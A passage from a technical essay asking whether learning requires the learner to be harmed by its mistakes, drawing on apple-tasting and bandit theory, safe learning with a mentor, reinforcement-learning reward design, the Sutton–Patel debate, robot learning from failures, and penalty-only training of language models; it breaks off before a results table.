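The learners above find out the right answer whatever they do. But a person who throws away an apple without biting it never finds out whether it was good, just as the forager who walks past an edible mushroom never does. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a model of this situation. Tasting a bad apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out the right answer only when it tastes. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two practical examples. People seldom correct a spam filter that hides a genuine message, because they rarely check their spam.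 And if a court keeps someone in prison because a program predicts another crime, nobody finds out whether the person would have committed it.

Suppose 10,000 apples of many kinds arrive one at a time. Only one kind is good, the learner doesn't know which, and that kind may never arrive. If the learner always found out whether each apple was good, it would make at most one mistake, as in the example with 1,024 questions. But if it finds out only by tasting, a learner that throws every apple away learns nothing. Suppose it tastes one apple in 100, chosen at random. It will then taste about 100 bad apples, and if the good kind does start to arrive, it will throw away about 100 of those before it tastes one, for a total of about 200 mistakes. Tasting more often would waste fewer good apples, but the learner would eat more bad ones.

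Helmbold and colleagues later proved a general bound that gives the same figure. Take a learner that always finds out the answer, and suppose it accepts at most *M*₊ bad apples and rejects at most *M*₋ good ones. They showed how to convert it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes over *T* apples is at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

In the example, *M*₊ is 0 and *M*₋ is 1, so the bound is 2 × √10,000 = 200.

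Now suppose that every kind of apple is good except one. The learner can taste everything and will eat at most one bad apple before it knows which kind to avoid. Both problems take only one mistake when no answers are hidden, so Raman and colleagues use the two examples to show that the difficulty comes from which answers stay hidden. They prove that in every apple-tasting problem with a correct hypothesis on the list, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows like the square root of the number of apples, or grows in proportion to the number of apples.

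All of this assumes that someone else decides which apple comes next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all the apples in advance and choose the order, which can greatly reduce its mistakes. Suppose that apples can differ in ripeness by arbitrarily small amounts, and that every apple riper than some unknown cut-off is good. An adversary who chooses the order can keep presenting apples close to the cut-off, so that the learner gets a constant fraction of them wrong. If the learner chooses, it can taste the apples from ripest to least ripe and stop at the first bad one, having made only one mistake.

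But choosing the order doesn't always help. Suppose there are 100 kinds of apple, with 100 apples of each kind, and at most one kind is good. Tasting one of each kind may mean eating 100 bad apples, and skipping a kind may mean wasting 100 good ones. Devale and colleagues find that when the learner chooses the order, the number of mistakes can grow in four ways: up to a fixed limit, at most as the logarithm of the number of apples, roughly as its square root, or in proportion to the number itself. An animal that explores can usually choose the order, unlike a learner with a fixed set of examples, so the animal could learn with fewer mistakes even if its mistakes never harmed it.

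Mathematically, wasting a good apple and biting into a bad one count equally as mistakes, even though only the second is unpleasant. It also doesn't matter who suffers. When the program wrongly predicts a crime, it makes a mistake in this sense, even though the prisoner is the one harmed.

### The price of trying things out

Bandit problems are similar, except that luck is involved. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and sees only the result of the option it chose. Its *regret* is how many fewer successes it can expect than if it chose the best option every time.

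In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on regret. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains it, any strategy that achieves the lowest possible regret must, in the long run, try each worse option at least a certain number of times. For options that either succeed or fail, the number of trials of a worse option is about

ln *T* / kl(*p*, *q*)

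Here *T* is the total number of trials, *p* is the success rate of the worse option, and *q* is the success rate of the best one. The quantity kl(*p*, *q*), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily results can distinguish the two rates. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives it as

kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

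Suppose a clinic has two treatments and treats 10,000 patients one after another. Unknown to the doctors, one treatment works 60% of the time and the other 50%. Since kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204 and ln 10,000 is about 9.21, the formula gives about 450 patients on the worse treatment. Each of them is 10 percentage points less likely to be treated successfully, so the clinic has about 45 fewer successes than if every patient had received the better treatment. Giving each treatment to half the patients would have resulted in 500 fewer. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of very many trials.

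If the clinic stops testing too soon, it may settle on the worse treatment. Suppose it drops any treatment that works five times or fewer in its first ten trials. A treatment with a true success rate of 70% will do that badly about 15% of the time. If the alternative works 60% of the time, the clinic will then have nearly 1,000 fewer successes over the rest of the 10,000 patients and never find out. To guard against this, it has to keep returning to the treatment that looks worse, though less and less often. Lai and Robbins's own method adds a bonus to each option's observed success rate and chooses the option with the highest total. An option's bonus shrinks as the learner tries it and slowly grows while the learner doesn't, so the learner never abandons an option for good.

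The bound applies only to strategies that do well whatever the success rates are. A clinic that always used the first treatment would have no regret if that treatment happened to be the better one, but it would do terribly otherwise. According to *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013), a learner can also keep its regret below a fixed limit, however long it goes on, if it already knows the best option's success rate and the gap between that rate and the others. If it knows only the gap, its regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of trials.

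These results come closest to supporting the claim that learning has to be costly, because a learner that starts without such knowledge can't do well in the long run without repeatedly choosing worse options. But the losses come from choosing those options, which doesn't require a wrong prediction. Late in the trial, the doctors may correctly predict that a treatment is worse and still give it to a patient to make sure. The 45 lost successes are also a loss to the patients. A program that assigned the treatments would work just as well after a failure as before it, so the failure would not be costly to the program.

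### Mistakes that cannot be undone

After a bad result in the clinic, doctors can still do better with the next patient. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory makes a similar assumption, that no single mistake does too much harm. The usual methods try everything to see what works, and a surgeon who learned that way would harm patients.

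*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing tells it which is which. Choosing at random gives it an even chance of being right, and any rule that favours one action has a lower chance if the other action is the good one. An agent that chooses wrongly learns exactly what its mistake was but can no longer use that information. Some definitions of successful learning hide this problem because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell does perfectly well by those definitions, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

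Enough small risks lead to much the same result. If each of the 100 bad apples in the earlier example had a 1% chance of killing the taster, the taster's chance of surviving all 100 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Because risks compound this way, a learner whose average performance is excellent can still be almost certain to die, so the 2024 paper multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

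Both papers address this by letting the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The agent should eventually do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, but this is impossible in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this by imagining a line of possible situations divided into many short sections, where the right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in its neighbours. If the agent rarely asks, most sections will contain no situation it has asked about, so it has to guess there and will be wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, but over a long enough time a catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even though the mentor would have avoided one.

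They then prove that the agent can succeed in a less hostile setting, where two conditions hold. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and an action the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a very similar one. The agent gives each policy in the class a weight. It asks the mentor questions at random times, and after each answer it lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed. Most of the time it follows a policy chosen according to these weights, but it asks for help if the policy recommends an action it has never seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. Over time, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor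 approaches zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will soon stop needing help. If one number describes a situation, the bound on the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like *T* to the power −1/6, where *T* is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 10% after a million steps. If a description takes ten numbers, the exponent is −1/42, and the bound is still about 72% after a million steps. Real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the bound would shrink even more slowly, though the agent might do better than the bound.

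The 2024 result is only about avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could often manage by doing nothing. The 2025 paper extends it to agents that also have to earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent again asks for help less and less often. In some conditions, an agent could even earn more reward than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent's reward approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best action. Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

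In the 2024 paper, the agent never observes how dangerous its actions were and never receives a penalty. It learns to avoid fatal mistakes entirely from the mentor's demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a learner has to suffer from its mistakes to learn from them. The danger is still the reason the agent should ask in unfamiliar situations, but the designers took it into account and gave the agent a rule.

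### Shifting the cost to someone else

Mentors must have learned from somewhere, and so must the people who write reviews, medical records and textbooks. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) calculate how much a learner benefits from what others have found out. They consider bandit problems with several learners, where one learner, the free rider, can watch another explore. The explorer's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, as Lai and Robbins's bound requires, but the free rider's regret never exceeds a fixed limit.

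A second clinic with access to the first clinic's records could therefore treat any number of patients and lose only a limited number of successes. It wouldn't need to know how the first clinic's patients fared, only which treatment each one received. As long as the first clinic's regret grows more slowly than its number of patients, the treatment it uses most often will almost certainly turn out to be the better one, so the second clinic can choose by counting how often each was used. One clinic still has to explore, but any number of others can use its records.

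This works because a treatment has the same success rate at both clinics. Jung and colleagues also consider learners with different needs, such as diners who care to different degrees about a restaurant's noise level, decor and vegetarian dishes. A diner can still explore less if her tastes are a suitable combination of other people's, but she has to know what they care about and how much they liked each restaurant. If she is the only person who cares about vegetarian dishes, she may learn almost nothing about them from other people's ratings, and she will have to try some restaurants herself.

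Another way to avoid costly mistakes is to test an action in an internal model before carrying it out. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett described imaginary creatures that differ in how they test their actions. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and those with bad behaviour die out. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat those that bring rewards, which works well unless an early try is fatal. Popperian creatures first try out actions in an inner model of the world, so that their hypotheses can die in their stead, as Popper said of people's theories. Dennett added Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, which also use tools that others have made, including words. A Gregorian creature can therefore both learn from others and test actions in its model, as someone does who reads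 about an avalanche and then imagines what would happen on the slope ahead. Engineers also test actions in a model when they train robots in simulation.

An internal model is limited by the information that went into it, and Li and colleagues give an example of where it stops helping. An agent has to cross a network of roads by one of three routes. The cost of each road depends on three features, and the agent knows which features each road has but not how much each feature adds to the cost. It takes the middle route, at a total cost of 13, and finds along the way that a road with all three features costs 3 and a road with only the first feature costs 1. A road with the second and third features must therefore cost 2. The agent can now work out that the bottom route costs 14 and reject it without taking it.

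The top route has roads with only the third feature, and the agent can't work out what they cost because it knows only that the costs of the second and third features add up to 2. If it guesses that each costs 1, it will estimate 14 for the top route and keep taking the middle one. Its predictions about the middle route will always be correct, so it will never receive an error signal. In fact the third feature costs nothing, and the top route would cost only 12. An agent that keeps track of what it doesn't know would try the top route once and find this out.

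Trying the top route is the right decision because the worst that can happen is an expensive trip. If the route might lead over a collapsed bridge, the agent should ask someone who has been there or look for other evidence. An agent can also get a lot of the evidence for an internal model just by observing. A child who watches cups fall off tables finds out what happens each time, like the learner in the halving algorithm, and can later work out that she shouldn't jump off the roof.

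Learning therefore requires someone to take a loss when only acting can reveal the answer, acting on the wrong option causes a loss, and nobody yet knows enough to work the answer out. The learner itself has to take the loss only if it also can't use anyone else's experience, either because nobody has been in a similar situation or because it can't ask them or see their records. This is more likely in the unfamiliar situations that step 1 of the argument is about, so a generally intelligent system would probably have to do some exploring of its own. But the bandit theorems show only that it must sometimes get less than it could have, not that its mistakes must leave it less able to function. Learning theory therefore gives a good reason to let AI systems explore, but so far no reason to make them vulnerable. However, it takes the learner's goal as given, and it doesn't rule out that learners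 that can be damaged do better in practice.

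## Reward, experience and feedback from a body

Reinforcement learning gives artificial learners goals and lets them find out what their actions lead to, so it is a natural place to look for AI systems that are harmed by their own wrong predictions. The goals are only numbers to maximise. Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward. A learner that predicts badly will usually end up with a lower total, but this doesn't settle whether the learner itself is any worse off.

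### Learning from a change of prediction

In chess, the usual reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. A learner that looked only at the final reward would find it hard to tell which of its forty moves was the bad one. It therefore learns to estimate the *value* of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from that state onward. Some tasks never end, so the total could be infinite. To keep it finite, the usual definition gives less weight to later rewards:

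*V*(*s*) = expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and as 8.1 when it comes two steps later.

When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it can compare its old estimate with a better-informed one. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

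δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Suppose a robot collects empty cans in an office building and gets a reward of 1 for each can. It estimates the value of a corridor as 5, finds no can there, and then enters a room whose value it estimates as 4. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 3.6 − 5 = −1.4. The robot then changes its estimate for the corridor by a fraction of the error, called the step size. If the step size is 0.1, the estimate falls from 5 to 4.86.

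The error here arises only because the robot's later prediction differs from its earlier one, since the robot has received no penalty. Had it picked up a can on the way, the error would still have been −0.4, because things would still have been going less well than it had predicted. A penalty that the robot had fully predicted would have produced no error. This kind of learning therefore depends on whether an outcome differs from the prediction, rather than on whether the outcome is bad.

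The correction can also come before the outcome. In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, a driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes she is still stuck on the highway and expects to need another 25. She can already raise her original estimate toward 50, although she isn't late yet.

### Whether a low reward is a cost to the agent

The sign of a reward often means nothing. Imagine a robot that wanders around a walled yard indefinitely, with a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the wall and 0 the rest of the time. Now add 1 to every reward, so that a bump brings 0 and everything else brings 1. In general, adding a constant *c* to every reward raises the value of every state by the same amount, whatever the robot does:

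*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ)

With *c* at 1 and γ at 0.9, every value rises by 10. Since all the options gain equally, the best policy stays the same, although a large constant can make it harder to learn in practice. If a negative reward were itself a harm, adding the constant would remove the harm without changing what the robot should do.

The constant does matter when the robot's choices affect how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it finds the exit, and the rewards add up. A five-step route gives a total of −5 and a ten-step route gives −10, so the short route is better. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the totals become 5 and 10, so the long route is better, and never leaving is better still because every further step adds another point.

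This is about as close as ordinary reinforcement learning comes to giving an agent a stake in continuing. But the designer can reverse it by subtracting 2 again, which suggests that the stake comes from how the designer scored the task, whereas death harms an animal wherever the zero point is set.

In Sutton and Barto's version, the can-collecting robot receives a reward of −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. Being stranded also stops the robot from working for a while, and would do so even without the penalty. The −3 is there to make the learner avoid being stranded. Without it, the robot would gain nothing by going back to its charger, because the rescuers recharge it anyway and searching until the battery ran out would earn at least as much reward.

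A penalty can therefore represent a cost without being one. This is easy to miss because of how Sutton and Barto's textbook separates an agent from its environment. The textbook counts anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. A broken arm is then a change in the environment that reduces the rewards the agent can get in future. If nobody repairs it, that is a cost in the full sense, and an ordinary learner can take it into account. Damage to the policy is harder to represent, because the standard set-up treats the policy as what chooses actions, not as something in the world that can break. Designers can also tie the reward to the agent's internal condition, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, but the reward still only measures that condition.

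### Resets and copies

A learner keeps everything it has learned after a reset. In another of the textbook's examples, a learner must balance a pole on a cart, and it does this better after the pole has fallen a thousand times than it did at the start.

Even if each attempt counts as a short-lived agent that the fall kills, that agent doesn't learn from its own destruction, because only its successors learn from the fall. The learner that persists from one attempt to the next does learn, but the fall doesn't destroy it.

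Copying allows an agent to be restored after a fatal mistake, much as a reset allows it to start an episode again. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas people could train a digital intelligence once and copy it, which he called a huge saving. If a household robot misjudges a staircase and is destroyed, its owner can load a saved copy of its weights into a new body. If the owner saves a copy every night, a mistake can erase at most one day's learning. Without a backup, a robot that had learned for ten years could lose as much in the fall as an animal could.

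Sutton thinks digital minds could still suffer loss. He imagines an agent sending out copies of itself, perhaps one to study Indonesia, and then taking in what they have learned. That information could contain viruses or hidden goals, and he warns that you could "lose your mind this way". An agent without a body could therefore be seriously harmed by wrongly predicting that a returning copy was safe.

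### Goals, ground truth and surprise

Sutton's 2025 case against language models is mostly about what they learn from. In the interview with Patel, he adopted the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he denied that language models have goals. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a goal, because predicting a token doesn't influence what the token is.

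Patel then brought up models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning and do seem to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Programming falls somewhere in between, because a coding agent has a goal but often can't work out what a change will do without running the program.

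A second objection is that language models lack *ground truth*, meaning something that shows whether a prediction or an action was right. A weather forecaster can check a forecast against the next day's weather, but Sutton argues that nothing shows whether a language model said the right thing to a user. He concludes that what the model learned from human text can't count as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be an early guess at some truth.

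Patel (2025) answered in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that a model of what people would say is a good enough place to start. Such a model will get some hard problems right, and a checker can then reward it for those answers. Nobody knows how to train a model from scratch to solve such problems. Patel borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which won't last forever but which industry needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

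Sutton replies that people who start with human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and that methods that learn from experience have always overtaken theirs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself and was better. Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman. The example supports Sutton's view that learning from experience works best in the end, but also Patel's view that imitation is not a dead end.

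Sutton also says that nothing surprises a language model. If you ask it what a user will say next, it will answer, but it won't change if the user says something else. Patel objects that training on text consists of predicting a token and updating when the prediction is wrong. For Sutton, though, the next token in training is what the model *should say*, not what the world does in response.

That distinction is fair for a model that learns only from other people's documents, but less so for an AI agent, which also processes error messages and other results of its actions. Developers could train the model to predict those results too, which would give it prediction errors about the consequences of what it does. Patel suggests something like this, though researchers have told him that the simplest version doesn't work very well.

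He wants such a method because a reward carries little information. If a model works through tens of thousands of tokens and then receives only a mark of right or wrong, it gets at most one bit. If it succeeds one time in ten, it gets about 0.47 bits per attempt on average.

Sutton agrees that the reward can't teach an agent everything. His design has a policy, a value function, a part that works out the agent's current situation, and a *transition model* that predicts what each action will lead to. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, including the reward, which is a small but crucial part. Someone who flies from California to Edmonton learns how such a trip works, even if nothing on the way was especially pleasant or unpleasant. So even in Sutton's design, an agent learns most of what it knows about the world by observing what happens, and little of it by being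 punished for wrong predictions.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that go on learning from their own experience. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base their argument on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Javed points out that the two largest AI systems in the world could not fully model each other, since each is as complex as the other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to whatever part of the world it is in.

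*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Javed and Sutton's argument that bigger computers won't solve the problem, because the same growth in computing power makes the world more complex. It contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models trained on different data converge on a shared representation of reality. If the hypothesis is right, an agent could practise in enough generated worlds and then cope with the real one without further learning.

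The 2026 interview is more conciliatory than the one with Patel. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, and he estimates that the fluent use of language is 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. Javed accepts any amount of initial training on text, but he objects that the model stops learning once people start using it. This is much closer to Patel's position, although Javed thinks their methods would require training a new model from the beginning, because it has to learn how to learn at the same time.

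Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat an agent as a finite pattern inside an infinite world that can carry out any computation, so the world is always larger than the agent. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

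They then score the agent by its *interactivity*. In their experiments, this is roughly the agent's prediction error if it stopped learning, minus its error if it continues. An agent that walks in circles scores almost nothing because its behaviour is easy to predict without further learning. An agent that moves at random also scores almost nothing, because learning doesn't help. To score well, an agent has to keep doing new things that it can learn to predict.

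Any agent that stops learning does worse than it could by this measure. That follows almost directly from the definition of the score, so it doesn't show that every useful task requires endless learning. But it does precisely describe an agent that must keep correcting itself, without requiring external reward or harm. In the experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the broad class to which language models belong, struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

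The big world hypothesis supports step 1 of the argument, that general intelligence requires self-correction in situations that training didn't cover. It doesn't support step 3, that the system must lose something when it is wrong, and Sutton doesn't claim that it does. He told Patel that the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. For animals it involves pain and pleasure, and he would also reward a better understanding of the environment. He doesn't require a body either. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he says that a machine that learns from experience "could live entirely on the internet", for example by learning to route packets of data better. Such a program would have a goal and would find out when a packet arrived late, but the late packet wouldn't damage it.

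### What a body supplies

Other researchers think a body is essential. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, so research should begin with embodiment and interaction instead of adding images and sound to text. This is partly an argument about what "general" means, since a system could be very capable at intellectual work and still be unable to untie a knot. But a body also provides information that is hard to get any other way.

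Javed gives the example of pronouncing "Paris". If he moved his tongue, lips and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out, because he has a different mouth. No teacher can give him the right movements, so he has to try some and listen. The same goes for a robot whose left motor has worn down a little more than its right. A manual can't specify how far that robot should turn the wheel on a given day.

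Bodies also change in ways that make old knowledge wrong. Some people lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Javed says they can learn to walk again over two or three years by looking at their feet.

Acting also leads to situations that no teacher demonstrated. *π*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains why imitating people doesn't make a robot reliable. A robot that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place leaves the object in a position that didn't occur in the demonstrations. The robot is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound until the task fails. The company says this matters less for systems with a static output, such as language models. But a language model that works as an agent can compound its errors without a body, for instance by editing the wrong file and then basing later work on that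 edit.

The argument for feedback from a body does not depend on the body being fragile. A robot arm that is cheap to replace gives its controller as much information about friction as an irreplaceable one would. This is therefore an argument for acting and sensing, and a further argument is needed to show that vulnerability matters too.

### Crashing in simulation

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers for Sequoia Capital, says that many of the newest self-driving companies trained their systems mainly in simulation, with some further training for real roads, and that this has worked well. Her account is evidence that a learner can learn about harm without being harmed, since a simulated car can hit a simulated lorry as often as necessary without any real damage.

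Javed answers that the simulation is good only because engineers kept correcting it. They built one, trained a car in it, found that the real car behaved differently, and tried again. The engineers, rather than the car, were learning from their errors in the real world. Sutton adds that a simulation is always tiny compared with the world, and leaves out things like the wear in a motor and what is going on in another person's mind. He and Javed want agents to learn in simulation, but in models that the agents build themselves and can fix when a prediction fails.

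Realistic failures are also hard to produce on purpose. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes two ways of producing failures for robots to learn from in a simulator. One is to move objects out of place, add noise to the controls or make the robot skip a step, such as lining up its gripper before closing it. This mostly produces obvious blunders. The other is to run versions of the robot's own model that haven't finished training. In the real world, such models often fail in ways that look almost exactly like success until the critical moment, when the gripper misses the object or lets go too soon.

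*F4R* (2026) starts from real failures instead. When a robot fails, the system identifies what went wrong and rebuilds the scene in simulation, where the robot practises before trying again in the real world. On four tasks, the robots succeeded 90% of the time in conditions they had not trained for, compared with about 71% for a method that imitated targeted human demonstrations on the same budget. The robot has to fail in reality to reveal the gap in its training, but it can do most of the practice in simulation, where failures do no harm.

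### What robots gain from their own failures

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2026) give some of the clearest measurements of what a robot gains from its own attempts. Their two-armed robot runs on a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model first learns from human demonstrations. Then the robot attempts the task many times, sometimes with a person taking over to correct it, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

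The reward is −1 for each time step, which favors speed, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. A second model is trained on finished attempts and learns to predict how much longer the robot will need. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle, it may not get stuck until it tries to insert the holder, but the predicted time can rise as soon as it makes the bad grip. The training procedure uses such changes in the prediction to label each action as good or bad, with a formula much like the temporal-difference error but spread over several steps. The robot's model then trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot goes back to work, the model's instructions include the label for good actions.

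When making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as they had after learning from demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. In a simpler T-shirt task, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without any human corrections, and their output rose by 50%. In the most specific test, the robot had to leave a T-shirt's collar centred and facing up, starting from a layout with which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

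These large gains support Sutton's claim that imitation isn't enough, but they don't show that the robot had to have anything to lose. A bad fold left the robot as capable as before, and somebody put the shirt back for the next attempt. The failure penalty was a number that the training procedure used afterward. The robots also learned from their successes, so failure can't account for the whole gain. *Failing Forward* (2026) describes another way to use failures as examples, in which a model learns to generate both successful and failed movements so that it can steer away from the failed ones.

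Robots that share a model can learn from each other's mistakes. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports that a single model controlling 16 two-armed robots improved as they accumulated experience, reaching an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots, which learned from their own attempts without new expert demonstrations. Success rates generally rose with the number of robots. The researchers then tested each model on two robots that hadn't helped collect the data, so any benefit those two got from dropped objects and missed grasps came from other robots' mistakes.

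No experiment here compares robots that can be damaged by their mistakes with otherwise identical robots that can't. Damage might still help in some way that these studies weren't designed to detect, but robots can clearly learn a lot from failure without being damaged.

### Learning after release

A model's weights usually stay fixed during use. By late 2026 there were exceptions, but they mostly learned in batches. Javed names two products of the code-editing company Cursor, its Tab autocomplete and its Composer model. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the model once for everybody. Amin and colleagues' robots also learn in rounds, and each round takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. The 96-robot system instead trains online, while the robots are still working.

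Javed objects to batches because he might want to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people who want to teach it something else. A human employee learns what a particular client likes from a few conversations. Language models can do something similar using notes and the text in their context, and Patel thinks developers might extend this, for instance by letting a model decide when to train itself on something it has just found out.

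Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also sees the present effort as a sign of how much is missing. AI companies pay for specially built practice environments to teach their models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this approach would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close, since such a learner could pick these skills up on the job.

The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. If a network updates all its weights on one new example, it can lose much of what it had learned. Large batches reduce the problem because they contain many different examples. *FailPatch* (2026) avoids forgetting in robots by leaving the original model unchanged and learning when to apply a correction.

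Sutton thinks the problem is "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly move when something new comes along. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with. Oak Lab hopes to combine these ideas over the next couple of years.

A model that learns continually seems vulnerable in a way a frozen model isn't, because an update can damage the weights it thinks with. This damage doesn't depend on the model having made a costly mistake, since a true and useful new fact can overwrite an old one just as easily. Engineers are trying to eliminate the effect because it makes models learn worse, and in the meantime they can restore an earlier copy.

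## How language models learn from penalties for wrong answers

A robot usually learns from its successes and failures together, so it is hard to say how much the failures contribute. The two are easier to separate in language models trained with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the method described earlier in which a program marks a model's answers right or wrong. Researchers can remove the rewards for right answers, remove the penalties for wrong ones, or make a wrong answer count nine times as much as a right one. These experiments show what a learner with nothing at stake can learn from penalties.

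### What a penalty does to the weights

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token *v* with logit *z*(*v*) is

π(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)) / (sum of exp(*z*) over the whole vocabulary)

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the training into *positive sample reinforcement*, which only makes right answers more probable, and *negative sample reinforcement*, which only makes wrong answers less probable. In principle both have the same aim, because any probability that wrong answers lose must go to right ones. But each update uses only a few sampled answers, so it matters which other answers gain or lose probability as a result.

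Suppose a model has to say what 7 × 8 is. It gives "54" a probability of 0.5, "56" a probability of 0.3 and "63" a probability of 0.2. It produces "54", and the checker marks this wrong. The push on the logit of the sampled token *y* is proportional to −π(*y*) × (1 − π(*y*)), and the push on every other token *v* is proportional to π(*v*) × π(*y*):

- 54: −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25
- 56: 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15
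- 63: 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10

If the logits changed by these amounts, the probabilities would become about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. Real updates are much smaller, and they change the weights, which affect many logits at once. "63" becomes more probable although it is also wrong, because the penalty contains no information about which of the other answers is right. The lost probability is divided among them according to how probable they already were. If the model later produces "63", another penalty will make that answer less probable.

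If the model had produced "56" and been rewarded, the pushes would have been +0.21 on "56", −0.15 on "54" and −0.06 on "63". A reward pushes down everything the model didn't produce. That is fine when only one answer is right, but a proof can often begin in several good ways, and rewarding one makes the others less likely.

The formula also limits the damage a penalty can do. A wrong answer contains plenty of ordinary grammar, but if the model gave a word in it a probability of 0.99, the penalty pushes that word down by only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Once the model stops producing wrong answers to a problem, the penalties for that problem stop too. But a penalty barely pushes up an answer to which the model gives a low probability. If the right answer had a probability of 0.001, the penalty on "54" would push it up by only 0.0005.

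### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The models produced eight answers to each problem. In one version of the training, the procedure ignored every right answer and only penalised wrong ones. In another, it ignored every wrong answer. The researchers compared both with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use right and wrong answers together. The first model gave these results on MATH problems it had not trained on:

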